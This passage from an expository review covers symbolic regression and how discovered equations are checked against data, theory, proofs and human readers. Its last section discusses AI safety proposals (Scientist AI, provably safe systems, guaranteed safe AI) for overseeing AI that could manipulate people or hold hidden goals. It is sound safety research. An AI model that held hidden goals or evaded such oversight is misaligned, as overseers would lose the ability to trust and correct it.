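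Large models aren't the most accurate in every complex field. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) cites evidence that large single-cell models don't yet outperform simpler methods at predicting how cells respond to perturbations.

### Why a failed search doesn't rule out a short formula

A search can fail because it lacks the right operator, variables or scale. Suppose a population changes each year from x to 4x(1 − x). After ten years, its size is a polynomial of degree 1,024 in the starting value, and any formula built only from the four arithmetic operators must contain x at least 1,024 times. A researcher with one measurement per decade would probably conclude that there was no compact law. With yearly measurements, the law is easy to find. A change of variable also makes the ten-year law short. If x = sin²θ, θ doubles each year, so the population after ten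 years is sin²(1024θ).

The right scale can also be coarser. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but its pressure, volume and temperature closely follow the ideal gas law. Programs sometimes find better variables themselves. Zanna and Bolton at first gave their program only velocities and their derivatives, and it repeatedly combined these into vorticity (the local spin of the water) and measures of stretching and shearing. They then rebuilt its library from those quantities. *Towards bridging the gap between data-driven and theoretical turbulence closures* (2026) connects another eddy equation, learned from climate-model data, to formulas that theorists had already proposed.

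A network's success doesn't show whether a compact law exists either. For cloud cover, a network with four inputs beat the formula with five, so a better function of those four inputs exists, but it may or may not have a short form. Even an exhaustive search rules out only the formulas it covers. There is no general test for whether data has a compact law, because no program can compute the length of the shortest description of every dataset.

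This argument also has a weakness, because if no failed search can count against a compact law, people can keep hoping to find one whatever the evidence. Bartlett and colleagues accept that highly complex systems may not have simple equations in a few variables. Repeated failure with varied inputs, scales and operators should lower our confidence that a compact law exists, especially if accuracy improves only gradually as formulas get longer, with no sharp jump along the Pareto front.

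### Between a short formula and a black box

One compromise is to keep a known law and learn a correction to it. Ocean models with a learned eddy rule already do this, using established equations for the large currents and a network only for the effect of the eddies. People can still read and check the established part. However, a network added to Kepler's law could learn to shorten Jupiter's period by 0.05 percent without anyone learning from it that Jupiter's mass is the reason. Symbolic regression can search for the missing term instead, as Bartlett and colleagues suggest. *Calibration of a neural network ocean closure* (2026) warns of another risk, that adjusting the eddy network while it runs inside an ocean model can break the physical symmetries that its original training promoted.

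Another option is a separate formula for each regime. Grundner and colleagues tried this with four types of cloud, defined by air pressure and the amount of water and ice. The new formulas reproduced the distribution of cloud cover better in some regimes, but the overall squared error rose from about 104 to 113, and the number of constants tripled to 33. Separate formulas also need care at the boundaries between regimes, or a tiny change in pressure could cause a jump in cloud cover.

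Posner and colleagues propose building models from reusable mechanisms, each consisting of some entities and a rule for how they change. They treat a scientific law as a mechanism with unusually broad scope, so the approach can also work in fields with no general law. Biochemists already do something similar when they use the Michaelis–Menten formula for many enzymes, changing only the constants. Nobody has a formula for a whole cell, but a biologist can read and test each reaction separately. Finding the right mechanisms is difficult, since even the best program in SysBio-SR often predicted well from the wrong reactions. A model of thousands of simple reactions can also be as hard to follow as a neural network, even if every reaction is correct.

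## Checking a discovered equation against background theory

When several formulas fit the data about equally well, a scientist can reject those that conflict with accepted laws. The weakest check is whether the units balance. A stronger one is whether the formula has the right signs and behaves correctly in limiting cases, such as when a mass becomes very small. Symmetries and conservation laws restrict the formula further. The strongest check is to derive the equation from background theory.

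### Three checks on a formula that fits its data

Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2021), in *AI Descartes*, ran symbolic regression on four binary stars, which are pairs of stars that orbit each other. Let p be the orbital period in years, d the distance between the stars in AU, and m₁ and m₂ their masses in Suns. In these units, Newton's version of Kepler's third law is p = √(d³/(m₁ + m₂)). The search instead gave its lowest error to

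p = 1/(d²m₁²) + 1/(dm₂²) − m₁³m₂² + √(0.4787d³/m₂ + d²m₂²)

The last two columns below are calculated from the two formulas.

| m₁, m₂ | d | Measured period | Lowest-error formula | Newton's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54, 0.50 | 107.270 | 1,089.0 | 1,088.4 | 1,089.4 |
| 1.33, 1.41 | 38.235 | 143.1 | 143.3 | 142.8 |
| 0.88, 0.82 | 113.769 | 930.0 | 931.4 | 930.7 |
| 3.06, 1.97 | 131.352 | 675.5 | 674.7 | 671.2 |

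The wrong formula fits the data better than Newton's law. Its error never exceeds 0.15 percent, while Newton's law is off by 0.63 percent on the last period.

The formula's units are inconsistent because it subtracts a mass to the fifth power from a time. Hidden constants could fix this, but each of the five terms would need its own constant with its own units. Newton's law needs only one, the gravitational constant G.

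**Limits and signs.** As m₁ approaches zero, the period should approach √(d³/m₂), but the formula's 1/(d²m₁²) term grows without limit. For the Earth, whose mass is 1/333,000 of the Sun's, the formula gives an orbital period of 111 billion years. For two stars of four solar masses each, 10 AU apart, it gives a negative period of −983 years.

**Symmetry.** The predicted period must not depend on which star we call number 1, but swapping the labels of the last pair lowers it from 675 years to 647. Conservation laws provide similar tests for equations that describe how a system changes. For example, friction must never add energy.

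A wrong formula can pass all three checks. One example is p = √(d³/√(m₁² + m₂²)). Its units balance, it has the right limit when either mass is tiny, and swapping the stars changes nothing. Data on planets could hardly rule it out, because even for Jupiter it differs from Newton's law by only 0.05 percent. For two equal stars, however, it predicts a period 19 percent too long. Without data on such stars, only a derivation would reveal the mistake.

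### AI-Descartes: proof, or distance from a proof

AI-Descartes (*Combining data and theory for derivable scientific discovery with AI-Descartes*, journal version 2023) automates the derivation check. Symbolic regression proposes candidate equations, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X tries to derive each one from axioms the user has written. For Kepler's law, the axioms define the centre of mass, the distance between the bodies, the gravitational and centrifugal forces, and the period. They also state that the two forces are equal and that quantities such as masses and distances are positive.

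None of the candidates for Kepler's law could be derived from the background theory. This is almost inevitable when constants are fitted to data. One candidate, √(d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂)), differs from Newton's law because its coefficient for m₁ is 0.9967 instead of 1.

The program therefore also measures how far each candidate is from the derivable law. The axioms determine the period for any masses and distance, so the program doesn't need the law as a formula. It finds the largest relative difference at the data points, then over every combination of values within the ranges of the data. Finally, it extends the range of one variable at a time by a factor of ten, to test whether the candidate depends on that variable correctly.

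| Data | Candidate | Largest error on the data | Largest distance from theory within the data's ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system | √(0.1319d³) | 0.64% | 0.52% |
| With exoplanets | √(0.1319d³/m₁) | 8.2% | 0.52% |
| With exoplanets | √(m₁²m₂³/d + 0.1319d³/m₁) | 16% | over 55,000% |
| Binary stars | the lowest-error formula above | 0.15% | no answer in time |
| Binary stars | √(d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂)) | 0.53% | 0.20% |

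(In the first three rows, p is in thousands of days. The planet's mass, m₂, is in Jupiters in the second and third.)

Theory can expose errors that held-back data would miss, as the third row shows. The dataset includes planets as heavy as Jupiter and planets as close to their star as 0.011 AU, but none that is both. For such a planet orbiting the Sun, the formula gives a period of 26 years, while theory gives the correct period of about ten hours.

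Checking a formula against theory can reveal errors in the data as well as in the formula. In the second row, the formula agrees with theory much better than with the data. Almost all of the 8.2 percent comes from one planet, listed at 0.063 AU with a period of 18.8 days. The formula fits the other 19 to within 1 percent, so the most likely explanation is an error in that planet's listed distance or its star's mass.

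For the binary stars, the check picked out the right candidate, although that candidate fitted the data worst of the three that Cornelio and colleagues list. It is the only one of the three that depends correctly on both masses and on the distance. Symmetry would then require replacing 0.9967 with 1, so that the formula treats the two stars alike.

The program handled constants better in a second problem, on how much gas sticks to a surface at a given pressure. It replaced each fitted number with an unknown and checked whether the formula could be derived from Irving Langmuir's theory of adsorption for some values of those unknowns. For methane on mica, p/(0.00927p + 0.0759), where p is now pressure, passed this test. Its maximum error was 12.6 percent, compared with 3.0 percent for the most accurate candidate, but that candidate predicted that gas would stick to the surface at zero pressure.

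For isobutane on silicalite, a porous mineral, a formula of the same form, also derivable from the axioms, was off by as much as 51 percent. A proof shows only that a formula follows from the axioms, and these axioms assume that every site on the surface is alike. Formulas equivalent to a version of the theory with two kinds of site fitted the data much better.

### AI-Hilbert: a law that comes with its proof

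AI-Descartes uses the axioms only after the regression has finished, so it can't find a law that the regression missed. *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues, 2023) describes AI-Hilbert, which searches for a law and its proof together. The method requires the axioms and the law to be polynomials. If the axioms are equations, a law follows from them whenever it is a sum of the axioms, each multiplied by some polynomial. Anyone given these multipliers can check the proof by algebra.

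Here is a small certificate for a light planet on a circular orbit around a star of mass M. Let a be its distance and w its angular speed, choose units in which G is 1, and let p be the period divided by 2π. The axioms are

w²a³ − M = 0 (gravity provides the acceleration)

wp − 1 = 0 (the definition of the period)

and the law is a³ − Mp² = 0. The certificate is

a³ − Mp² = p² × (w²a³ − M) − a³(wp + 1) × (wp − 1)

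Multiplying out the right-hand side cancels every term that contains w and leaves the left-hand side. If both axioms hold, the right-hand side is zero, so the law must hold too.

To find such a result, AI-Hilbert writes the law and the multipliers as polynomials with unknown coefficients, up to a chosen degree. Each power of the variables must have the same coefficient on both sides, which gives a set of linear equations. Axioms that are inequalities need a harder form of optimisation. The program then minimises

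error on the data + λ × distance from theory

where the distance is the size of whatever part of the law the axioms can't account for, and λ sets how much theory counts relative to data.

If the background theory is complete, the program needs no data. It derived the formula for the power that two orbiting bodies radiate as gravitational waves, which both AI Feynman and Eureqa had failed to find from data. Setting up that problem took about four hours on a machine with 640 gigabytes of memory, and solving it took less than seven seconds.

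Data can make up for missing axioms. AI-Hilbert needed 71 noiseless data points to recover Kepler's law with no axioms, and still needed 46 when it had every axiom except the definition of the centre of mass. Those four axioms therefore reduced the data required by only 25 points.

Contradictory axioms are more dangerous, because anything follows from a contradiction. AI-Hilbert gives each axiom an on–off switch, limits how many can be on, and uses the data to help choose which. In one test, Cory-Wright and colleagues added a false version of Kepler's law to the five correct axioms. Using data on four binary stars, the program excluded the false axiom and found the right law. In another test, it excluded a Newtonian assumption about light in favour of a relativistic one. This task was easier because the researchers had required it to exclude one of the two.

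The certificate printed for Kepler's law in the 2023 preprint has a wrong sign in one multiplier. Multiplying it out leaves an unwanted term in the two forces, which disappears when the sign is reversed. The mistake doesn't affect the law, but it shows why a certificate is useful, because a reader can check it with patience and school algebra, without having to trust the program.

The method couldn't handle problems with more than 15 variables and certificates of degree 20 or higher, and it has no direct way to express integrals or differential equations. Failing to find a certificate doesn't prove that none exists, since one may exist at a higher degree.

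### Building the checks into the search

A program can also use background theory to avoid generating bad formulas. Bartlett and colleagues list units, symmetries, conservation laws and known limits among the constraints that can guide a search. AI Feynman uses units to simplify a problem before its search begins. PhySO, which Wassim Tenachi and colleagues introduced in 2023, enforces consistent units while a neural network writes the formula symbol by symbol, so it could never write the binary-star formula above. If the formula so far reads "d +", the next part must be a distance, so the program gives a lone mass a probability of zero.

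*Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider range of constraints. A language model generates possible facts about the subject, such as that bacteria grow poorly at extreme temperatures. Human experts filter these, and the model writes short programs that test each candidate formula against the facts that remain. Early in the search, a formula that fails a test loses little of its score, because it may be a useful step towards a better formula. The penalty rises as the search continues.

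They also prove that, if the true law satisfies every constraint, the constraints tighten an upper bound on a formula's error on new data. As with KeplerAgent, a false constraint can steer the search away from the true law.

Such a mistake is easier to notice if the check comes after the search, because a formula that fails the check is still available, along with its fit and the reason it failed. There is no such record of a formula that the search never generated. Checking afterwards is therefore safer when the background theory itself is in doubt.

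### Proof checkers and automated proof

Finding proofs was a serious bottleneck in AI-Descartes. Its theorem prover ran out of time on nine of the 14 adsorption formulas, including two equivalent to the two-site version of Langmuir's theory. AI systems have since become much better at writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, judge that people can now largely leave the proof of a stated theorem to AI. Current systems could therefore probably settle many of the cases that AI-Descartes could not.

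Lean also needs definitions and theorems to work from. In 2024, Maxwell Bobbin and colleagues formalised derivations in chemical physics, including Langmuir's theory. *Lean4Physics* (2025) covers college-level physics, and the community library Physlib extends to electromagnetism and quantum field theory.

Formalising accepted theory can reveal mistakes in it. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, set out to add a standard result from a widely cited 2006 paper to Physlib. The result gives a condition under which the energy in an extension of the standard theory of particle physics can't fall without limit. Tooby-Smith found a case that meets the condition but whose energy still falls without limit, and verified this in Lean. The error affects only borderline cases, so few later results are likely to depend on it. But the 2006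 paper was one of the first physics research papers anyone had tried to formalise, and Tooby-Smith had chosen it partly because an error seemed unlikely. An automatic check that took the 2006 theorem as an axiom could have approved a false equation.

A valid proof can also prove the wrong thing. Suppose an AI system defines the period of an orbit as √(d³/(m₁ + m₂)) and then proves a theorem called "Kepler's third law". Lean will accept the proof, but the theorem only repeats the definition and contains nothing about gravity. *AxQM* (2026) describes this error and a related one, in which a critical step of the argument is assumed rather than proved. It found examples in published benchmarks for quantum information theory. No proof checker can detect these errors, because logic alone can't determine whether a definition matches the physical object.

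When proofs take little effort, the work therefore shifts to the definitions and assumptions, which AI still handles less well. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) proposes that an AI system write the derivation in Lean and list every assumption it had to add, and that a person approve or reject each one. The person can then skip the algebra, but needs to know the subject well enough to recognise a false assumption.

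### Can such a check accept anything new?

The central objection to this check is that any law derivable from accepted theory was already implicit in it, and a truly new law may fail because it contradicts the theory. Einstein's formula for time dilation, for instance, contradicts Newtonian assumptions about light, so a program that required full agreement with those assumptions would have rejected it.

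The first half of the objection is too strong, because a consequence of known laws can be a real discovery if nobody has derived it. Einstein published general relativity in 1915, but the formula for gravitational-wave power that AI-Hilbert rederived dates from 1963.

The second half has a partial answer, because a failed derivation can show which assumption is missing or wrong. In the example above, suppose we know that wp = 1 and have found a³ = Mp² in data, but have no theory of gravity. Substituting 1/w for p gives w²a = M/a². The left-hand side is the planet's acceleration, so the missing axiom is that gravity weakens with the square of the distance.

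Srivastava, Dash and colleagues (2025) present AI-Noether, a program that automates this kind of reasoning for polynomials. It takes a law that can't be derived from the known axioms, combines it with those axioms, and breaks the solutions of the combined equations into their simplest pieces. It then tests whether adding any equation that defines one of these pieces would make the law derivable. When they removed Newton's law of gravitation from the Kepler axioms, the program returned it as the only candidate. Across nine problems, the program recovered a single missing axiom in almost every case. With two or three missing, its success rate was between 25 and 60 percent.

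Different axioms can sometimes explain the same law. Srivastava and colleagues list six pairs that do so in one toy problem. When they removed the relation wp = 1 from the Kepler problem, the program also suggested wp = −1, which works algebraically but makes either the period or the angular speed negative. Other alternatives are harder to dismiss. For the motions of stars in galaxies, either dark matter or a different law of gravity could repair the derivation. The failed derivation narrows the question to those assumptions, but new measurements have to decide between them.

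A derivation can also fail for minor reasons, such as a fitted constant of 0.9967 instead of 1 or a prover that ran out of time. Researchers should rule these out before questioning the theory. Even then, they shouldn't automatically reject a formula that fails. If it predicts new data well but still can't be derived, it deserves more attention than one that passes.

A more practical problem is that few fields have axioms to check against. Cornelio and colleagues noted that even in physics, little background theory existed in machine-readable form. Lean libraries are adding more, and Krippendorf and colleagues point out that a derivation can start from the equations a calculation uses, without a single set of axioms for all of physics. That works for orbits and adsorption, but nobody can write down axioms that imply a rat's choices. The basic physics of cloud cover is known, but no one has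 derived from it how cloudy an 80-kilometre cell should be. In such fields, researchers have to rely on the weaker checks, such as SciLaws-Bench's requirements about signs and limits.

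## Experiments on how people read formulas and catch their errors

When a field has no axioms to check an equation against, people have to find errors in the equation mostly by reading it. Reading a formula can mean calculating its output by hand, saying what each part does, connecting the parts to known quantities, or noticing that something is wrong. The same formula can be easy to read in one of these ways and hard to read in another.

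*Scaling up unbiased search-based symbolic regression* describes the motion of a pendulum gradually coming to rest by e^(−x) cos(6x), where x is time. Rearranging the same symbols gives e^(−x cos(6x)). Both formulas take five steps to calculate, and both have nine nodes in their expression trees, so they are equally complex by node count, the usual measure. In the original, e^(−x) describes how the swing shrinks, and cos(6x) describes the back-and-forth motion. A physicist can also connect the 6 to the pendulum's length, which would be about 27 centimetres if x is in seconds. In the rearranged formula, no part describes the shrinking. Its output is also never negative, so the pendulum would never cross to the other side.

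The same paper fits the motion with a sum of five cosines, from 0.06 cos(4x) to 0.08 cos(8x), and reports that both formulas predict well outside the fitted data. But a reader who knows that the pendulum stops can reject the sum for long times without new data, because all five terms repeat after a time of 2π. At that time, the sum puts the pendulum back at its starting position of 0.80, while the decaying formula gives 0.002.

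### Copying, calculating and choosing

Icke and Rosenberg (2012), in *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data*, tested 20 people who had or were pursuing graduate degrees, in fields from physics and biology to accounting. Each person saw a formula for ten seconds, wrote it down from memory, and rated how hard it was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 1 (very difficult). The table shows six of the 25 formulas. The last column comes from a rule Icke and Rosenberg fitted to the ratings.

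| Formula | Nodes | Correct copies (of 20) | Median rating | Rating from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2t + uy | 7 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| log(x) + log(y) − log(t) − log(x) | 11 | 12 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| (z/x) + ((x/y)/(t/u)) | 11 | 7 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| ((tx)/u) − ((y − z)/x) | 11 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| ((0.2e^(−2x))/(z + x)) − (√y/(ux)) | 17 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| (tx) + (uy) + (zy) + (xu) + (tz) | 19 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

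Twelve people copied the row of logarithms correctly, but only two managed the difference of two fractions, which has the same number of nodes. People also found the 17-node formula harder than the 19-node one. The rule is

rating = 0.22 + 0.090 × nodes + 0.085 × depth − 0.26 × blocks − 0.10 × average block size

where depth is the number of levels in the expression tree and a block is a self-contained chunk, such as each of the four logarithms. For formulas of equal size, deeper nesting raises the rating, while more blocks or larger ones lower it. Size alone explained 79 percent of the variation in the ratings, so node count is a reasonable first measure. The full rule did better, with a correlation of 0.96 between its ratings and the real ones, although 25 formulas are few for a rule with five fitted constants.

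Showing people a formula for ten seconds and then having them write it on a blank page largely tests memory. The row of logarithms simplifies to log(y/t) because x cancels out. The experiment didn't test whether the twelve people who copied the row had noticed this, but a scientist would need to know that x cancels before deciding whether it belongs in a law.

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, asked questions that require more understanding. Their online survey used 1,000 randomly generated formulas and collected 2,672 answers from 334 people, whom they reached through university departments, Reddit and Twitter. Half the questions tested simulatability, the ability to work out a formula's output. In one, respondents had to choose the value of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) from four options when x₁ is 8 and x₂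 is 6.28. The correct answer was −41. The other half tested decomposability, the ability to understand a formula part by part. In one of these, respondents had to judge whether 5√sin(x − 3.14) is bounded and always defined for x between −1 and 1. It is bounded, but it is undefined for positive x, where the sine is negative.

Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by people's confidence in them, and fitted this rule:

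score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n − 3.4f − 4.5c

Here ℓ is the number of nodes, n is the number of operators, f is the number of non-arithmetic operators, such as sines and square roots, and c is the length of the longest chain of these nested directly inside one another. Adding "+ y" to a formula lowers its score by 0.9 points, while wrapping that chain in one more such function lowers it by 8.6.

De Franca, Virgolin and colleagues argue in *SRBench++*, a 2024 extension of the SRBench benchmark, that f(x) + h(x)g(x), with eight nodes, can be easier to reason about than f(g(h(x))), with four. The rule also favors the longer formula, scoring it about seven points higher if f, g and h are functions such as sines.

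But the rule explains only about half of the variation in the survey results. It also gives the two pendulum formulas the same score, because they have the same operators and neither nests one function directly inside another. Because the researchers pooled both kinds of question, the rule can't show whether some formulas are easy to calculate but hard to take apart.

Readers may also differ in which formulas they find interpretable. In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021), 61 engineering students repeatedly chose the more interpretable of two formulas while a genetic program searched data on house prices or credit approvals. A neural network learned each student's preferences and steered the search towards them. The networks then ranked about 9,000 formulas. On a scale where 0 means the same order and 1 is the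 value expected by chance, the rankings for two students differed by 0.13 on average, while a student's ranking differed from a ranking by node count by 0.25. Some pairs of students disagreed strongly. The average agreement may be partly an artefact, though, because every network first learned the 2020 rule.

Afterwards, the students compared formulas from their own searches with about equally accurate ones from searches that had minimised node count. Among the more complex house-price formulas, they preferred their own by about 20 percentage points. On the credit data they slightly preferred the node-count formulas, and among simpler formulas they had little preference either way. The students didn't know what the variables meant, so they could judge only how a formula looked.

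These studies have had limited influence on how researchers measure legibility. *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) still measures it by node count. The system in *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* has a language model rate the "physical interpretability" of each candidate, with instructions to give accuracy more weight.

### An expert's trust

SRBench++ asked a specialist in infectious diseases to judge formulas for the COVID-19 pandemic. The competing programs used data from New York State to predict cases, hospital admissions and deaths two weeks ahead. For each program's best formulas, the specialist rated the statement "I trust this model" from 1 to 5.

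One person, a co-author of the paper, gave all the ratings. The screen showed the formula and plots of its predictions alongside the program's name, accuracy and simplicity score, so a high rating could reflect any of these. The final ranking combined trust with accuracy and simplicity, and uDSR, a program that mixes several search methods, came first. Its formula for deaths was a plausible and fairly simple linear model with one interaction between variables.

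de Franca and colleagues are open about the difficulties. Even a specialist must first decide what makes a model interpretable, comparing every pair of formulas would take too long, and other researchers can't rerun a personal judgement when new programs appear. A trust rating also doesn't show whether the specialist would notice a mistake.

### Transparent models and missed mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested whether seeing a model's formula helps people catch its errors. In four experiments, 3,800 lay people in the United States estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear model. Some saw the formula and its prediction, and others saw only the prediction. In the first three experiments, the formula used either two or eight features of the flat, which makes expression trees of 9 and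 33 nodes. Every version gave the same predictions for ordinary flats.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at working out what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, although following them more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula were worse at working out the model's predictions than those who saw no formula.

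The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms a flat had, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from how unusual the flat was. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the groups didn't differ significantly. In the fourth, some participants also saw a message that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made people worse at correcting the price without the message, but this effect essentially disappeared with it.

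The formula helped the researchers find the mistake, even though it hindered people who were pricing one flat after another. The researchers designed the unusual flats after seeing how much the model added for a bathroom, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box.

Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024), in *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, also found that readable models can lead people to rely on them too much, even after accounting for what people believed beforehand. Over-reliance differed between models that seemed equally readable. In a related experiment, *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman showed people one model in two logically equivalent forms, one a set of conditions connected by "and" and "or" and the other a sum of points. People relied more on the points version and made worse errors with it. When the points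 were not whole numbers, people behaved much as they did with the conditions. Scientific laws also have equivalent forms, such as a^1.5 and a√a, so the way a program simplifies its output might affect how critically people read it.

*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* describes five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance in some conditions. The paper argues that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit.

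### Do these results apply to scientists?

The apartment-price experiments are weak evidence about how scientists decide whether to accept a new law. Participants received a fixed payment of $1 to $2.50, so they earned nothing extra by studying the formula. A scientist may spend weeks on a single equation, knows which signs and limits to check, and could lose their reputation by getting it wrong. A linear price formula also gives readers fewer ways to spot a mistake. The false binary-star formula in the previous section had inconsistent units, gave the Earth a year of 111 billion years, and produced a different answer when the two stars' labels were swapped.

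The experiments are more relevant once people have accepted a formula and are applying it to many cases. An engineer who uses a published strength formula for an unusual steel is in much the same position as the participants who priced the three-bathroom flat. The same remedy might work, since software can easily warn users when an input is outside the range of the fitted data.

Expertise helps but doesn't guarantee a correct reading. The DataDIVER team initially misread one of its own programs for human learning. In medicine, DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports a study in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good when primary care physicians and lay people judged images. But an explanation of one recommendation about an image is quite different from a formula that a reader can test.

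No one seems to have published an experiment in which working scientists look for mistakes in discovered equations from their own field. The graduates in the 2012 study copied meaningless formulas, and SRBench++ relied on one specialist. A useful experiment would give specialists several equations, some with a wrong sign or limit, and compare how many errors they find with how many a similar group finds by querying a black box.

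### Checking an explanation in words

A language model can explain a formula to readers who find the mathematics hard, but the explanation can be wrong even if the formula is right. *Evolving Explanations* (Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler, 2026) introduced an automatic check. One copy of Llama 3 8B, a small and fairly old language model, describes a formula found by PySR. Another copy turns the description back into a formula, and software compares the two formulas at 200 points. If they differ at any of these points by more than 2 percent of the standard deviation of the quantity being predicted, the first copy writes a more detailed description. The descriptions have five levels of detail, from a sentence about the overall trend to a full account of every term.

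Of 250 runs, 84 percent passed, but the pass rate on the hardest dataset was 62 percent. The same formula often needed a different level of detail in its description from one attempt to the next, so much of the difficulty came from the language model. A stronger model would probably do better.

A pass means that the description preserved the formula, so it guards against invented or missing terms, but it doesn't show that a person would understand the description. Most of the successful descriptions passed at the second level, where the prompt requires only each term and the direction of its effect. But a fitted coefficient can't be recovered from a direction alone, so descriptions of formulas with such coefficients must have included the numbers anyway, and some may have been little more than the formula written out in words.

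The check works equally well on formulas that fit the data poorly. On one dataset, PySR's formulas explained only 12 to 30 percent of the variation, yet 90 percent of the runs passed. Mayrhuber and colleagues consider this an advantage, because users get an accurate account of what the formula computes whether or not it is good science. They leave tests with human readers to future work.

Translating a description back into a formula can't test a claim about why a term is there. *Beyond Equation Search* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ClosureBench, a benchmark that checks some claims of this kind. An AI agent runs simulated experiments to find a relation missing from a known system of equations, such as the rate at which two substances exchange heat, and its findings go into a written report. A separate language model then compares each statement in the report with the record of the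 investigation.

Across three agent designs, each run with three language models, the record fully supported between 48 and 68 percent of the statements. A second score measures whether the report identifies true properties of the hidden relation, such as which variables matter and what happens at extreme values. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.47, where 1 means finding every listed property and claiming nothing else. The best-supported reports, at 68 percent, scored only 0.37 on this measure, so a report can be mostly supported by the record and still miss much of how the relation works. To check the language model's verdicts, two of the paper's authors labelled 200 of the statements.

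## Whether explicit theories make a scientific AI easier to oversee

Anyone who has a formula can test it without knowing how a program found it. Several AI safety researchers want to extend this advantage from single equations to whole AI systems. They argue that people could oversee a powerful AI more easily if it stated its theories of the world openly and used them to answer questions.

### Three proposals

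*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system with two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect, written in ordinary or formal language, and gives each a probability based on the data. An inference machine then combines the theories to estimate the probability of any answer to a question. The system has no goals and keeps no memory between questions. Its designers expect the theories to be readable because shorter ones start with a higher probability, as in the Bayesian machine scientist.

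In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that people write a specification and an AI write a program, together with a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification. Hardware would run only programs that come with such a proof. Tegmark, who also helped design AI Feynman, expects neural networks to discover useful algorithms but not to be the final product, because their workings are too messy to verify.

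In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose a verifier that would check an AI's proposed actions against a safety specification, using a separate world model to predict their consequences. The AI itself would not need to be readable. They rank world models by how much safety each would provide. A black-box simulator is near the bottom. Above it are causal models generated by machine learning, then causal models that human experts have fully audited, and then models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) extends the idea to agents that would keep refining their predictive models as they act, while building symbolic versions that a verifier can analyse.

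### Scientist AI in 2026

Bengio now develops Scientist AI at LawZero, a nonprofit. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted him as "very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. In July, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a formal safety case. The full case appears in Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

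The design now has a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true, and an Explainer, which proposes other statements that bear on the question. The Predictor also assigns probabilities to these statements. The system averages over several sets of them and can return them with its answer.

Suppose the question is whether a steel part will fail in a fast impact, and the Explainer proposes the statement "the published strength formula holds at this speed". The Predictor assigns that statement a probability of 70 percent, and assigns failure a probability of 10 percent if the statement is true and 50 percent if it is false. The overall probability of failure is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 22 percent. An engineer who knows that nobody has tested the formula at such speeds might replace the 70 percent with 30, which raises the result to 38 percent. The explicit steps let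 the engineer find the doubtful one, but they don't show why the Predictor assigned 70 percent.

The safety case depends less on such explanations than on how the Predictor learns. Training never rewards it for the effects of its answers on the world, so it has no direct incentive to manipulate anyone. Bengio and colleagues prove that

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

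A Predictor is "dangerous" if it would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit, even behind a guardrail that withholds risky answers. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The inequality follows almost directly from these definitions. The important claims are that R and C are small, which the paper argues for but does not test by measurement.

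One of its examples is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which would have to misjudge 100 risky replies to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues call the figures illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But independence is an especially poor assumption for a system that reasons from theories, because a single false belief, such as that flattery never harms healthy people, could cause all 10,000 errors. The theorem measures safety relative to what the training data support, so it doesn't protect against a false belief that the data support. A stated theory would be most useful in this case, since a reader who spotted the sentence expressing that belief could correct every error that depends on it.

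The paper reports no experiments with a trained Predictor and leaves tests of its main assumptions to future work. LawZero describes the system's predictions as "transparent, auditable and verifiable", but for now this is a design goal.

### What a stated law shows an overseer

The case for explicit theories has four premises: the system states its theory, people or tools can check it, the system's answers follow from that theory, and checking it takes less work than redoing the research. Equation discovery provides some evidence on each.

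A stated law answers some of an overseer's questions but not others.

| Question | Does the formula answer it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Which variables affect the prediction? | Yes | – |
| What happens at extreme values? | Yes, by calculation | – |
| Will other people get the same prediction? | Yes, from the same inputs | – |
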